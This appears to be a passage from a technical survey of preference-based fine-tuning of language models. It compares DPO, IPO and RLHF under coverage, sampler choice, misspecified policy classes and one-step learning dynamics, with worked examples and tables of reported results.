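*Global coverage* with constant *C* means that no policy makes any response more than *C* times as likely as the reference policy does. Since a policy can put all its probability on any one response, every response must have a reference probability of at least 1/*C*. Song and colleagues prove that if the reference policy gives some response zero probability, a policy can satisfy the accuracy condition and still have a penalised objective of minus infinity.

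The construction again has three responses, the third of which the reference policy never produces. Lowering the implicit reward of each of the first two by √ε from its value under the optimal policy reduces their total probability to $e^{-\sqrt{\varepsilon}/\beta}$, and the third response gets the rest. With ε = 0.01, the third response's probability is 9.5% for β = 1 and 63% for β = 0.1. The accuracy condition does not rule this out, because it averages only over responses from the reference policy.

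The infinite loss comes from dividing by zero in the KL divergence. If the reference policy assigned the third response a probability of one in a million instead of zero, a learned policy that assigned it 9.5% would add only about 1.1 to the divergence. The proposition also shows only that a bad policy exists, and does not establish that gradient descent finds it.

For the positive results, Song and colleagues bound the shortfall from the optimum by a multiple of

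$$C\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for DPO},\qquad C_{\mathrm{KL}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\ \text{ for two-stage RLHF}$$

The constant *C*<sub>KL</sub> covers only policies within a certain KL divergence of the reference policy. If the reward model's outputs lie between −*R* and *R*, the KL penalty in RLHF keeps this divergence to at most 2*R*/β.

Neither constant is small for response sets of realistic size. For twenty-token responses, *C* is at least the number of responses, 10⁹⁴. A policy with a divergence of 2 can put about 1% of its probability on a response with a reference probability of 10⁻⁹⁴, so *C*<sub>KL</sub> can be around 10⁹². If the optimisation is exact, the closed form gives a much smaller constant. Provided that *R* also bounds the true rewards, neither the optimal policy nor the RLHF policy can make a response more than $e^{2R/\beta}$ times as likely as the reference policy does.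 For *R* = 1 and β = 1, this bound is about 7.4, however rare some responses are.

The separation between RLHF and DPO depends on the reward model being bounded. Song and colleagues acknowledge that without this condition, RLHF would also fail on their counterexample. They also show that DPO has the same guarantee as RLHF if one excludes policies too far from the reference policy. Their practical version of this restriction, hybrid preference optimisation (HyPO), adds a KL penalty to DPO and estimates it from unlabelled responses generated by the current policy.

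| Model and task | Measure | DPO | HyPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B, summaries | Win rate judged by GPT-4 | 42.2% | 46.4% |
| | KL divergence from the reference policy | 44.9 | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B, summaries | Win rate judged by GPT-4 | 44.4% | 50.5% |
| | KL divergence from the reference policy | 69.0 | 49.0 |
| Llama 3 8B Instruct, chat | Length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2.0 | 28.4% | 30.7% |

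The lower divergence is expected because HyPO penalises divergence directly. The higher win rates are better evidence that controlling the policy on its own responses helps. HyPO did worse than published PPO results on the summaries, so coverage may not be the whole explanation.

Song and colleagues also ran DPO with and without features. In a log-linear simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, the data covered 50 responses but not the best one. The probability of the preferred responses fell while that of the unseen best response rose. They then gave 500 responses independent logits, with data on half of them, and reported that the average probability of the unseen half increased.

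Plain gradient descent from a uniform policy cannot produce that increase. Each comparison raises one logit and lowers another by the same amount, so the sum of the compared logits stays constant. With that sum fixed, the sum of their exponentials is smallest when the logits are all equal, as they are at the start, so training can only increase it. The unseen logits do not change, so the unseen half loses probability. The tabular assumption alone therefore does not explain the reported result, though a non-uniform start or an adaptive optimiser could.

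### When the sampler decides which response is best

Even if every response appears in the comparisons, their frequencies can affect the answer. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* studies this mainly for IPO, whose tabular optimum has a closed form for any preferences. If μ is the distribution from which both responses in a comparison come,

$$\pi^*(y)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\exp\big(P(y\succ\mu)/\beta\big)$$

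where *P*(*y* ≻ μ) is the average win rate of *y* against responses from μ.

Suppose that people prefer *b* to *a* and *b* to *c* 55% of the time each, and *a* to *c* 95% of the time. These preferences contain no cycle, and *b* beats both alternatives. No Bradley–Terry rewards fit them, because *b* beats *a* and would therefore have to beat *c* more often than *a* does. With a uniform sampler, the average win rates are 63% for *a*, 53% for *b* and 33% for *c*. For β = 0.1 and a uniform reference policy, IPO gives *a* a probability of 0.71 and *b* only 0.26, because *a*'s large margin over *c* raises its average win rate. If 90% of the sampled responses are *b* and 5% each are *a* and *c*, *b* gets 0.45 and *a* gets 0.34. *a* overtakes *b* when *c* makes up more than one in nine of the sampled responses.

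DPO changes its ranking at the same point. At its tabular optimum, the policy's predicted win rate for each response against μ equals the actual win rate, and the predicted rate rises with the implicit reward. DPO therefore orders the implicit rewards as IPO does, although the probabilities differ.

The paper's general results for IPO are these:

- For any fixed sampler there are preferences under which a response that beats every other one does not come first.
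- If such a response exists, some sampler puts it first. One that returns this response most of the time will do.
- Some preferences without cycles have an order that no sampler reproduces in full.
- If preferences are *strongly transitive*, every sampler gives the right order. This means that the preference for the first of three ranked responses over the last is at least as strong as either preference between neighbours. Bradley–Terry preferences always satisfy this.

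Even then, the sampler affects how far apart the responses' probabilities end up under IPO. With rewards of 1, 2 and 0 for *a*, *b* and *c*, β = 0.1 and a uniform sampler, IPO makes *b* 7.7 times as likely as *a*. If only 1% of the sampled responses are *c*, IPO makes *b* 10 times as likely as *a*. Comparisons with a bad response do little to separate two good ones, since both usually win. The paper proves that the same effect occurs when there are a few good responses and many poor ones. DPO's tabular optimum does not depend on the sampler in this way when preferences follow Bradley–Terry.

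### Training again on the model's own output

In practice, developers often train in rounds, with new comparisons from the latest model and sometimes a new reference policy. *How Sampling Shapes LLM Alignment* models this with two settings. A share λ of the sampled responses comes from the current policy and the rest from a fixed distribution. The reference policy is a geometric mixture that gives the current policy weight α and the original reference policy weight 1 − α. Up to a constant, each round of IPO then gives

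$$\log\pi_{t+1}(y)=\alpha\log\pi_t(y)+(1-\alpha)\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)+\frac{1}{\beta}P(y\succ\mu_t)$$

When α = 0 and λ = 1, a policy that this update leaves unchanged is the penalised Nash equilibrium of the self-play methods. *Preference Tuning with Human Feedback on Language, Speech, and Vision Tasks* (2024) likewise describes an online version of IPO as equivalent to Nash-MD.

The update need not settle there. For a cycle of three responses in which each preference holds with probability ½ + *m*, and with uniform starting distributions, the uniform policy is a fixed point. It is unstable if

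$$\alpha^2+\frac{m^2\lambda^2}{3\beta^2}>1$$

With preferences of 80% (*m* = 0.3), β = 0.1 and a fixed reference policy, the left side is 3 if all responses come from the current policy, and training oscillates. If half of them do, the left side is 0.75 and the policy returns to the fixed point after a small disturbance. If the reference policy is always the latest model (α = 1), any share of on-policy responses causes oscillation. The paper also proves that training converges from every starting policy when α and λ/β are small enough, regardless of the preferences.

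When the preferences contain no cycles, the danger is that the policy will return only one response. The paper proves that this happens for IPO with α = 1 if the preferences are strongly transitive and clearly separate neighbouring responses. With α < 1, the policy keeps some variety but may become very concentrated.

In DPO with Bradley–Terry preferences, the penalty limits how far the policy moves in each round, but not how far it moves in total if the reference policy is renewed every round. For a tabular policy, each round multiplies the probabilities by $e^{r(y)/\beta}$ again, so five rounds with β = 1 have the same result as one with β = 0.2. With rewards of 1, 2 and 0, the probability of *b*, the response with reward 2, is 0.67 after one round and 0.993 after five.

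The paper's experiments applied the IPO formula 3,000 times to preferences among four responses, constructed from human ratings in the HelpSteer data set. As predicted, oscillations grew stronger and policies more concentrated as α and λ/β increased. The experiments did not train a language model, so the policies were still tables. Each pair of responses was compared on a randomly chosen quality, such as correctness or helpfulness. Some of the 118 cyclic cases may therefore come from switching criteria rather than from anyone's cyclic preferences.

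Xu and colleagues used a similar procedure on a language model, with new responses and the latest model as the reference policy in each round. Over four rounds of DPO, the harm score fell from −5.2 to −8.8, −10.2 and −11.1, where lower means safer. The tabular formula predicts this continued movement, but the harm score does not measure whether the responses also became less varied.

The sampler also matters when a network cannot represent the optimal policy. How often it draws each comparison then affects which policy minimises the DPO loss, even if preferences follow Bradley–Terry exactly.

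## Policy classes that cannot represent the optimum

If a policy class does not contain π\*, no setting of its parameters makes every implicit reward gap equal to the true one. DPO and two-stage RLHF weight the remaining errors differently, so they can arrive at different policies from the same class, even with unlimited data and exact optimisation.

### What replaces the closed form

For RLHF with a correct reward model, the best policy in the class generally has no formula, but it does satisfy a condition, which follows from the gradient of the penalised objective. Shi, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, derive this gradient for any differentiable policy. With δ for the true reward gap minus the implicit one, as in the convergence proof, it is

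$$\nabla J=\tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}_{y,y'\sim\pi_\theta}\Big[\delta(y,y')\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y')\big)\Big]$$

DPO follows a similar expression. With Δ for the error in the predicted preference probability and μ for the distribution of compared pairs, its descent direction is

$$-\nabla\mathcal L_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{(y,y')\sim\mu}\Big[\Delta(y,y')\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y')\big)\Big]$$

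A tabular policy can set every error to zero, which makes the RLHF and DPO gradients vanish however the errors are weighted. In a smaller policy class, some errors remain, and the gradient vanishes when the weighted errors cancel. For RLHF, these are errors in reward on the policy's own responses, while for DPO they are errors in preference probability on the pairs that people compared.

Gopalan and colleagues describe the DPO solution as a projection. Let $\mathcal R^\beta$ be the set of implicit rewards that the class can express, and let $n(y,y')$ be the number of times people compared a pair. With preferences from a true reward $r^*$, the implicit reward that DPO learns is

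$$\hat r_{\mathrm{DPO}}=\arg\min_{r\in\mathcal R^\beta}\sum_{y,y'}n(y,y')\,\mathrm{KL}\Big(\sigma\big(r^*(y)-r^*(y')\big)\,\Big\|\,\sigma\big(r(y)-r(y')\big)\Big)$$

Each divergence is between two yes-or-no distributions, the true preference and the predicted one. The result follows because, with unlimited judgements, the DPO loss on a pair equals this divergence plus the entropy of the true preference, and no policy can change the entropy. If $\mathcal R^\beta$ contains the true reward up to a constant for each prompt, every divergence can be zero and the counts are irrelevant. Otherwise the counts help determine which policy minimises the loss.

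### One weight for three responses

Gopalan and colleagues demonstrate this with the log-linear policy introduced earlier, whose logits for *a*, *b* and *c* are *t*, −*t* and 0. The rewards are 1, 2 and 0 and the reference policy is uniform. With β = 2, the implicit rewards are 2*t*, −2*t* and 0 up to a constant. If people compare only *a* and *c*, DPO matches the true gap of 1 by setting 2*t* = 1. Other comparisons lead to very different values:

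| Comparisons | *t* | Expected reward | Penalised objective |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only *a* with *c* | 0.5 | 0.88 | 0.722 |
| Only *a* with *b* | −0.25 | 1.09 | 1.052 |
| Only *b* with *c* | −1 | 1.42 | 0.888 |
| All pairs equally often | −0.21 | 1.08 | 1.048 |
| None: best policy in the class | −0.33 | 1.13 | 1.055 |

The reference policy scores 1 in both columns, so comparing only *a* with *c* makes the policy worse than no training. It lowers the probability of *b*, the best response, from 0.33 to 0.19, because this class cannot raise the probability of *a* without lowering that of *b*. Comparing only *b* with *c* moves the policy in the right direction, but so far that the penalty outweighs the extra reward.

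The reversal does not require that people never compare the other pairs. If *a*–*b* and *b*–*c* comparisons are equally common, DPO moves the wrong way once *a*–*c* comparisons are more than about 3.6 times as common as either. In a simulation with 50 comparisons of *a* with *c* and five of each other pair, Gopalan and colleagues obtained *t* = 0.40 and an expected reward of 0.895. With ten comparisons of each pair, they obtained −0.43 and 1.17. (Both values of *t* correspond to β = 1.)

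The reference policy in this example is uniform and draws all three pairs equally often, so a skew of that size can arise only if some other process selected the comparisons. The example also satisfies the global coverage condition of Song and colleagues, with a constant of only 3. It does not contradict their guarantee for DPO, because that guarantee assumes an accurate implicit reward, which this policy class cannot represent.

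To find what RLHF would do, Gopalan and colleagues approximate the penalised objective near the reference policy, using a linear term for the reward and a quadratic term for the penalty. The maximiser of this approximation is one natural gradient step of length 1/β. As in the earlier guarantee for shared weights, this step is a least-squares fit of the advantages. Under the uniform policy, the advantages are 0 for *a*, 1 for *b* and −1 for *c*. The closest multiple of (1, −1, 0) has coefficient −1/2, and dividing by β gives *t* = −0.25. The exact optimum is about −0.33, so the approximation has the correct sign but is somewhat too small in magnitude.

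RLHF with a correct reward cannot end with less expected reward than the reference policy, provided that the class contains the reference policy. The reference policy incurs no penalty, so a policy that maximises the penalised objective must have at least as much expected reward. However, this guarantee depends on the reward model. If people compared only *a* with *c*, no reward model could learn the reward of *b*. Gopalan and colleagues avoid this by still including the other comparisons, though rarely, which is enough when data are unlimited. If the reward model had the form (*w*, −*w*, 0), RLHF would fit the same reward as DPO and return the same bad policy. RLHF does better in this example only because its reward model is more flexible than its policy.

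### AuxDPO

AuxDPO, the remedy that Gopalan and colleagues propose, gives DPO some of this flexibility. It adds an adjustable offset to the implicit reward of each response during training and discards the offsets afterwards. The offsets must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\mathrm{offset}(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big]=0$$

so that, near the reference policy, they describe only those parts of the reward to which the best policy in the class would not react. In the example, the condition requires *a* and *b* to have equal offsets. The true reward then splits into two parts:

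$$(1,\,2,\,0)=\big(-\tfrac12,\,\tfrac12,\,0\big)+\big(\tfrac32,\,\tfrac32,\,0\big)$$

The policy supplies the first part and the offsets supply the second. Every gap is now correct, so the result no longer depends on the comparison counts. With β = 2, the first part gives *t* = −0.25, the local RLHF solution. The comparisons still have to link all three responses, because if only *a* and *c* are compared, many combinations of *t* and offsets fit equally well.

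The guarantee holds for sufficiently large β, because it relies on the approximation around the reference policy. With β = 10, the local solution is −0.050 and the exact optimum is −0.053, but even this optimum raises the expected reward only from 1 to about 1.02. With β = 1, the local solution is −0.5 and the exact optimum is about −1.0. AuxDPO reached −0.5 in both simulations with the three responses, so it moved in the right direction but only about halfway to the exact optimum.

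For language models, Gopalan and colleagues use two offsets per comparison and replace the exact condition with a penalty computed on each batch. They tested the method on three models. For the in-domain runs, they trained on 80% of a benchmark and tested on the rest. For the out-of-domain runs, they trained on UltraFeedback, a large preference data set. The table shows the percentage change, relative to the model before training, in how often a model scored the better response above the worse one.

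| Model | Benchmark | DPO, in-domain | AuxDPO, in-domain | DPO, out-of-domain | AuxDPO, out-of-domain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| | RewardBench 2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| | RewardBench 2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
| | RewardBench 2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

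The accuracy of generated answers is more informative than accuracy at ranking two given responses, because a model that ranks well may still write poor answers. On MMLU-Pro, a test with ten options per question, Llama 3.1 8B answered 25.4% of questions correctly before training. After out-of-domain training, this rose to 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After in-domain training, it was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO.

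Gopalan and colleagues also varied how much of each model they trained, from a small adapter in the last block up to all weights. AuxDPO's advantage was especially large when they trained only the last block or the adapter, as one would expect if a limited policy class is the cause. But none of the experiments with language models included two-stage RLHF, so they do not show whether AuxDPO comes close to the RLHF solution. AuxDPO also uses much more memory than DPO. On the 8-billion-parameter model, it reserved 81 GiB on most GPUs, compared with 26 GiB for DPO.

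### Which class is too small?

Gopalan and colleagues restrict the policy and assume the reward model is right. Shi and colleagues also cover the cases where the policy is unrestricted, the reward model is wrong, or both. They judge each method by the penalised objective under the true reward, and they assume unlimited comparisons and exact optimisation in both stages of RLHF. Assuming exact optimisation favours RLHF, because its objective is not concave and may be hard to optimise fully in practice.

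| Policy class contains π\* | Reward class contains the true reward | Better method | Online DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Neither, both reach π\* | Can speed up training |
| No | Yes | RLHF, or a tie | Does not close the gap in the example given |
| Yes | No | DPO, or a tie | Not needed, since DPO reaches π\* |
| No | No | A tie if both classes express the same rewards, otherwise either | Can beat both when the classes match |

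The examples behind the table use the same one-weight policy with new rewards: *a* and *b* both have reward *r*, and *c* has reward 0. People have no preference between *a* and *b*, and they prefer each to *c* equally strongly. DPO with equally frequent pairs therefore leaves the policy uniform for any *r* and β. RLHF with the true reward can do better by raising the probability of one of the good responses, which also lowers the probability of *c*, but only if β is below *r*/3. With a stronger penalty, the uniform policy is best for RLHF too.

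Shi and colleagues also construct a case where RLHF does worse than DPO, by restricting the reward model instead of the policy. The policy can be any distribution, but the reward model must give *c* the average of the rewards of *a* and *b*. The best fit is a constant reward, so RLHF returns the reference policy, while DPO finds π\*.

If the reward and policy classes are both too small but express the same rewards up to a constant, fitting the reward model and training with DPO are the same problem. The policy class then contains the exact optimum for the fitted reward, so RLHF returns the DPO policy. DPO and RLHF can therefore be equivalent even when the policy is not tabular and its class does not contain the true optimum, as long as both use the same comparisons. Shi and colleagues credit the first result of this kind to *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (Gokul Swamy and colleagues, 2025).

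When one class is larger than the other, a better fit to the preferences does not guarantee a better policy. In an example with true rewards of 1, 1 and 0 and β = 0.1, Shi and colleagues give RLHF a single possible reward, which wrongly ranks *c* above *b*. DPO fits the preferences better but scores 0.667, compared with 0.729 for RLHF. Some of these examples show only that a gap exists. In one, DPO outperforms RLHF despite RLHF's larger reward class, but the difference in the objective is about 0.000005.

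### Whether a better sampler helps

The two gradients at the start of this section suggest a way to repair DPO: choose the compared pairs so that its gradient resembles that of RLHF. The PILAF sampler, which Feng and colleagues proposed in 2025, does this. It takes the policy-guided mixture from the convergence proof and multiplies each response's sampling probability by its probability under the current policy, up to normalisation. Each pair then has a weight proportional to

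$$\frac{\pi_\theta(y)\,\pi_\theta(y')}{\sigma'\big(\hat r_\theta(y)-\hat r_\theta(y')\big)}$$

As in that proof, the denominator cancels the slope of the sigmoid, so DPO follows the RLHF gradient if the errors are small. By Shi and colleagues' bound, each pair's contribution is off by at most about 5% when rewards are between 0 and 1 and implicit gaps are within 0.1 of the true ones. The bound loosens quickly as rewards grow, and under misspecification the errors need not become small during training.

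Their counterexample has rewards of 12, 12 and 0, with β = 1 and *t* between −2 and 2. RLHF goes to either end of this range and scores 9.9. DPO and online DPO with PILAF both stay at the uniform policy and score 8. The example depends on the reward gap of 12, at which people prefer the better response 99.9994% of the time. Dividing both the rewards and β by 100 leaves the best policy for RLHF unchanged but makes the sigmoid almost linear over the relevant gaps. PILAF then pushes the policy away from uniform after any small disturbance, and the policy ends where RLHF's does.

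When the reward and policy classes match, ordinary online sampling can be enough to beat RLHF. Shi and colleagues change the rewards to 24, 12 and 0. With pairs from the uniform reference policy, DPO and RLHF both settle at *t* ≈ 0.76 and score 15.6. Online DPO, which draws both responses from the current policy, reaches *t* = 2 and scores 20.3. It does better because it gets new comparisons of the policy's own responses, which RLHF could also use if it refitted its reward model during training.

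### Experiments with restricted networks

Shi and colleagues tested these predictions on GPT-2 Large, a 774-million-parameter model, with prompts about safety. They used an existing harmlessness model as the true reward so they could measure success exactly. They restricted the policy by freezing the first half of its blocks, and the reward model by training only its last block and output layer. Each experiment compared RLHF with online DPO using three random seeds.

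RLHF did better than DPO with a restricted policy and the true reward, but worse with a fully trained policy and a restricted reward model. It also did worse with both restricted, which Shi and colleagues attribute to the weak reward model. With neither restricted, they multiplied the rewards by 0.4, 1 and 4, and RLHF gained a clear advantage as the scale grew. This agrees with the bound for PILAF.

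These results match the predicted directions, but two features of the design complicate the explanation. In the experiments with a strong reward model, RLHF used the harmlessness model's numerical scores instead of learning a reward, while DPO received only comparisons based on those scores, so RLHF also had more detailed feedback. Nobody measured whether the fully trained network could represent π\* or how far freezing moved it from doing so.

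### The price of a denser target

RLHF can also have an advantage when the reward and policy classes both contain their targets but comparisons are limited. Shi and colleagues find no difference for log-linear policies over whole responses that use the same features as the reward, which agrees with the earlier comparison of Nika and colleagues' bounds. The difference appears when the policy generates token by token, because its choice of the first token must depend on the rewards of later ones.

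In their construction, a response has two tokens. The reward of the first depends on only *k* of *d* features, but the optimal policy's weights for that token also include the expected value of what follows, which can involve all *d*. Reward learning can exploit the simpler structure with a penalty on the absolute size of the weights. With *n* comparisons, the mean squared errors in the reward gaps are of order

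$$\sqrt{\frac{k\log d}{n}}\ \text{ at most for reward learning},\qquad \frac dn\ \text{ at least for DPO}$$

The first expression is smaller only while *n* is below about $d^2/(k\log d)$. For 4,096 features of which ten matter, that is about 200,000 comparisons, ignoring constants. With 60,000 comparisons the two expressions are 0.037 and 0.068, but with a million they are 0.009 and 0.004. Above the threshold, the theorem no longer separates DPO from reward learning. This does not mean that DPO overtakes reward learning, because an ordinary reward fit also has an error of order *d*/*n* at most. The corresponding bounds on the quality of the final policies separate the methods only up to about 15,000 comparisons, again ignoring constants and data-dependent factors.

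The lower bound also assumes that the dense part of DPO's target is unknown, though in this construction one could calculate it from the features and the reference policy. A version of DPO that penalised departures from this part would need to learn only *k* new weights, and the proof for reward learning would apply to it too. The result therefore concerns DPO without this penalty.

In a matching experiment, Shi and colleagues trained a DPO policy and a reward model from the same GPT-2 network, using between 1,000 and 9,000 comparisons. When data were scarce, the reward model was more accurate than the DPO policy at judging both overall quality and safety. This supports the predicted direction but does not show that sparsity was the reason.

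### How far a large network is from its target

A large network may not need to represent every distribution over texts. If it can fit the reward gaps on the responses that matter, we can infer little about it from the examples with one weight. Suppose some policy in the class matches every compared reward gap to within ε. Each of its divergences in the projection formula is then at most ε²/8, so the DPO solution's average divergence is also at most ε²/8, regardless of the comparison counts. For ε = 0.1, the bound is 0.00125.

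The bound is looser for rare comparisons. A pair that makes up 1% of the data could have a divergence of up to 0.125, which is enough to allow a prediction of an even split where people favour one response 73% of the time (a divergence of 0.111). The bound also doesn't constrain responses that people never compared.

AuxDPO itself provides an argument for near-realisability. Its condition on the offsets, as implemented, involves one gradient vector for each response in the data. UltraFeedback has about 340,000 comparisons, which give at most 680,000 vectors, and an 8-billion-parameter model has far more weights than that. If the vectors are linearly independent, small changes to the weights can produce any combination of implicit rewards on these responses, and only zero offsets satisfy the condition. Gopalan and colleagues avoid that solution in large models by forcing the offsets to stay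 above zero. They do not report whether the gradients are independent. If they are, AuxDPO's gains in fully trained models must come from something other than local misspecification on the training data.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, likewise assume that the approximation error is small for networks with many more weights than data points, but they do not measure it. Such networks also overfit single yes-or-no labels more easily.

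### A condition that the table does not need

Yang and colleagues claim that DPO and RLHF have equivalent objectives if and only if π\* gives the preferred response in every compared pair a higher probability than the rejected one. In their notation, the condition is

$$\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)}>-\frac{r^*(y_w)-r^*(y_l)}{\beta}$$

The condition can be tested directly on a tabular policy with β = 1, where responses *a*, *b* and *c* have rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and reference probabilities of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05. The optimal policy π\* gives them probabilities of 0.854, 0.129 and 0.017. It still favours *a* over the better response *b*, so the condition fails. But people prefer *b* to *a* 73% of the time, so the DPO loss on this pair is smallest when the implicit reward gap is exactly 1. That gap multiplies the reference odds of *b* against *a* by *e*, from 1/18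 to 0.151, which matches the odds under π\*. If people compare all pairs, DPO's minimiser is therefore π\*, even though the condition does not hold.

In an appendix, Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the substitution behind DPO works in either case. They attribute the difference to the shape of the loss, which always falls as the policy favours the preferred response more strongly. This is true if each pair has one fixed label. Under the Bradley–Terry model, however, people choose *a* over *b* in 27% of judgements, and the loss on those judgements rises as the policy favours *b* more strongly. With fixed labels, DPO and RLHF with the true reward have different optima even when the condition holds. For example, from a uniform reference policy, DPO drives the gap to infinity while π\* keeps it finite. The condition is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the two methods to have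 the same optimum.

The condition describes how much a policy can change under the KL penalty. For Llama-3-8B-Instruct with β = 0.1, Yang and colleagues find that it fails for 45.5% of the pairs in their data. For these pairs, an exact RLHF policy would also leave the preferred response less likely than the rejected one. The reward adds 0.20 to the log-ratio on average, while the log-ratios under the reference policy have a standard deviation of 46.7. Differences in length may account for much of that spread, because a longer text usually has a lower total probability.

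Yang and colleagues propose an alternative, constrained preference optimisation (CPO), which adds a margin to the DPO loss so that training continues past this point. On Arena-Hard, CPO won 32.6% of comparisons and DPO won 28.9%. The difference was larger when they first trained the reference model on rejected responses. With 20% of the data used in this way, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 27.6% for CPO and 17.2% for DPO. A margin can therefore help when the reference policy is poor, but it changes the objective. A model trained exactly on the original RLHF objective would, like DPO, stay close to the poor reference policy.

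## How one update changes other responses

A network that can represent π\* still has to reach it by gradient steps, and every step changes weights that all responses share. The gradients of two responses determine how far a step on one moves the other.

### The first-order formula

One DPO step on a single comparison changes the parameters by

$$\Delta\theta=\eta\beta g\,\big(\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big)$$

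where η is the learning rate and *g* is 1 minus the probability that the policy currently predicts for the observed preference. At the start of training *g* is 1/2, and it shrinks as the margin grows. For a small step, the log-probability of any response *z* to any prompt *x′* changes by the inner product of its own gradient with this movement:

$$\Delta\log\pi(z\mid x')\approx\eta\beta g\,\big\langle\nabla\log\pi(z\mid x'),\ \nabla\log\pi(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi(y_l\mid x)\big\rangle$$

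It helps to separate the logits from the softmax. Let $K(z,y)=\langle\nabla f_\theta(z),\nabla f_\theta(y)\rangle$ be the inner product of two logit gradients, where each response comes with its prompt. Then

$$\Delta f(z)\approx\eta\beta g\,\big[K(z,y_w)-K(z,y_l)\big],\qquad \Delta\log\pi(z)\approx\Delta f(z)-\sum_{y}\pi(y)\,\Delta f(y)$$

with the sum running over all responses to the same prompt as *z*. A rising logit is therefore not enough. To first order, a response gains probability only if its logit change exceeds the average change, weighted by the current probabilities.

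The matrix of all these inner products is the *empirical neural tangent kernel*. Arthur Jacot, Franck Gabriel and Clément Hongler introduced the neural tangent kernel in 2018 for very wide networks, where it stays almost constant during training. "Empirical" means that the kernel is computed for a particular network at a particular point in training. In a language model it changes as training proceeds, so the formula describes only one step at a time. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, derive the same decomposition for individual tokens. To draw conclusions about many steps, they assume only that the relative influence of one training example on the others stays fairly stable.

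### What the table rules out

In a table, *K* is the identity matrix, so the step raises the preferred response's logit by *s* = ηβ*g*, lowers the rejected one's by *s* and changes no other logit on any prompt. If *R* is the total probability of the responses outside the comparison, the preferred response's new probability is exactly

$$\pi'(y_w)=\frac{\pi(y_w)e^{s}}{\pi(y_w)e^{s}+\pi(y_l)e^{-s}+R}=\frac{\pi(y_w)}{\pi(y_w)+\pi(y_l)e^{-2s}+Re^{-s}}$$

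The last denominator is 1 when *s* = 0 and less than 1 when *s* is positive. So in a tabular model, a step on a single pair cannot lower the probability of the preferred response, however large the step. This still holds if the two logits move by different amounts, as they may with an optimiser such as Adam. Preference data sets often have only one comparison per prompt, and on such data tabular DPO raises the probability of every preferred response at every step.

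Several comparisons on one prompt can break this pattern. Suppose the policy gives *b* a probability of 0.8 and *a* and *c* 0.1 each, and people prefer *b* to *a* and *a* to *c*. If each comparison raises the preferred response's logit by 0.1 and lowers the other's by 0.1, the changes to *a* cancel, while *b* gains 0.1 and *c* loses 0.1. The probability of *a* falls from 0.100 to 0.093, although *a* won one of its comparisons. This fall moves *a* towards its optimal probability, which is 0.043 with the earlier rewards of 1, 2 and 0 and β = 1.

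### The same step with one shared weight

Now let the policy have a single weight, and let the logit of each answer about boiling water be that weight times the number of qualifications in the answer:

- "At 100 °C." has none.
- "At 100 °C at sea level." has one.
- "At 100 °C at sea level, if the water is pure and the pot has no lid." has three.

The weight starts at 0, so each answer has probability 0.333. People prefer the answer with one qualification to the one with none, and nobody judges the third. With β = 1 and a learning rate of 0.6, *s* is 0.3, and the same step gives very different results in the two policies:

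| Answer | Logit change, table | New probability, table | Logit change, shared weight | New probability, shared weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No qualification (rejected) | −0.3 | 0.240 | 0 | 0.208 |
| One qualification (preferred) | +0.3 | 0.437 | +0.3 | 0.281 |
| Three qualifications (not judged) | 0 | 0.324 | +0.9 | 0.511 |

The preferred answer becomes more likely relative to the rejected one in both policies, so the DPO loss falls in both. With the shared weight, however, the preferred answer's logit changes by only 0.3, while the average change is 0.4. The first-order formula therefore gives a drop of 0.1 in the preferred answer's log-probability. The true drop is 0.17, because the logarithm of the softmax denominator is convex. When logits are linear in the weights, this convexity means that the formula never underestimates the new log-probability.

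More training makes the shift larger. If 73% of people prefer the one-qualification answer, DPO fits their preferences exactly when the weight reaches 1. At that point the rambling answer has a probability of 0.84 and the one-qualification answer has a probability of 0.11.

### Likelihood displacement in real models

*Unintentional Unalignment* (Razin, Malladi and colleagues, 2024) defines *likelihood displacement* as a fall in the average log-probability of the preferred responses while training reduces the loss. The earlier tabular example with two comparisons also meets this definition. Displacement is benign if the probability goes to responses as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if it goes to much worse ones.

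Their simplest experiment comes as close to the conditions of the tabular proof as a language model can. It uses one prompt, one comparison and responses of a single token, so the set of responses is just the vocabulary. Each prompt contains a statement, and the model has to say whether it agrees. After a round of supervised fine-tuning on the preferred tokens, Razin and colleagues trained each model with DPO on one randomly chosen prompt, and repeated this ten times. A table would raise the preferred token in every run. The models did the opposite (the probabilities show the largest drop during training, averaged over the ten runs):

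| Model | Preferred over rejected | Probability of the preferred token | Tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | Yes over No | 0.96 → 0.27 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 → 0.01 | "No" after a space, but also "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.77 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 → 0.44 | Other spellings of "no", but also "yes" and "Yeah" |
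| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 → 0.03 | Other spellings of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 → 0.39 | Other spellings of "sure", but also "Maybe", "No" and "Never" |

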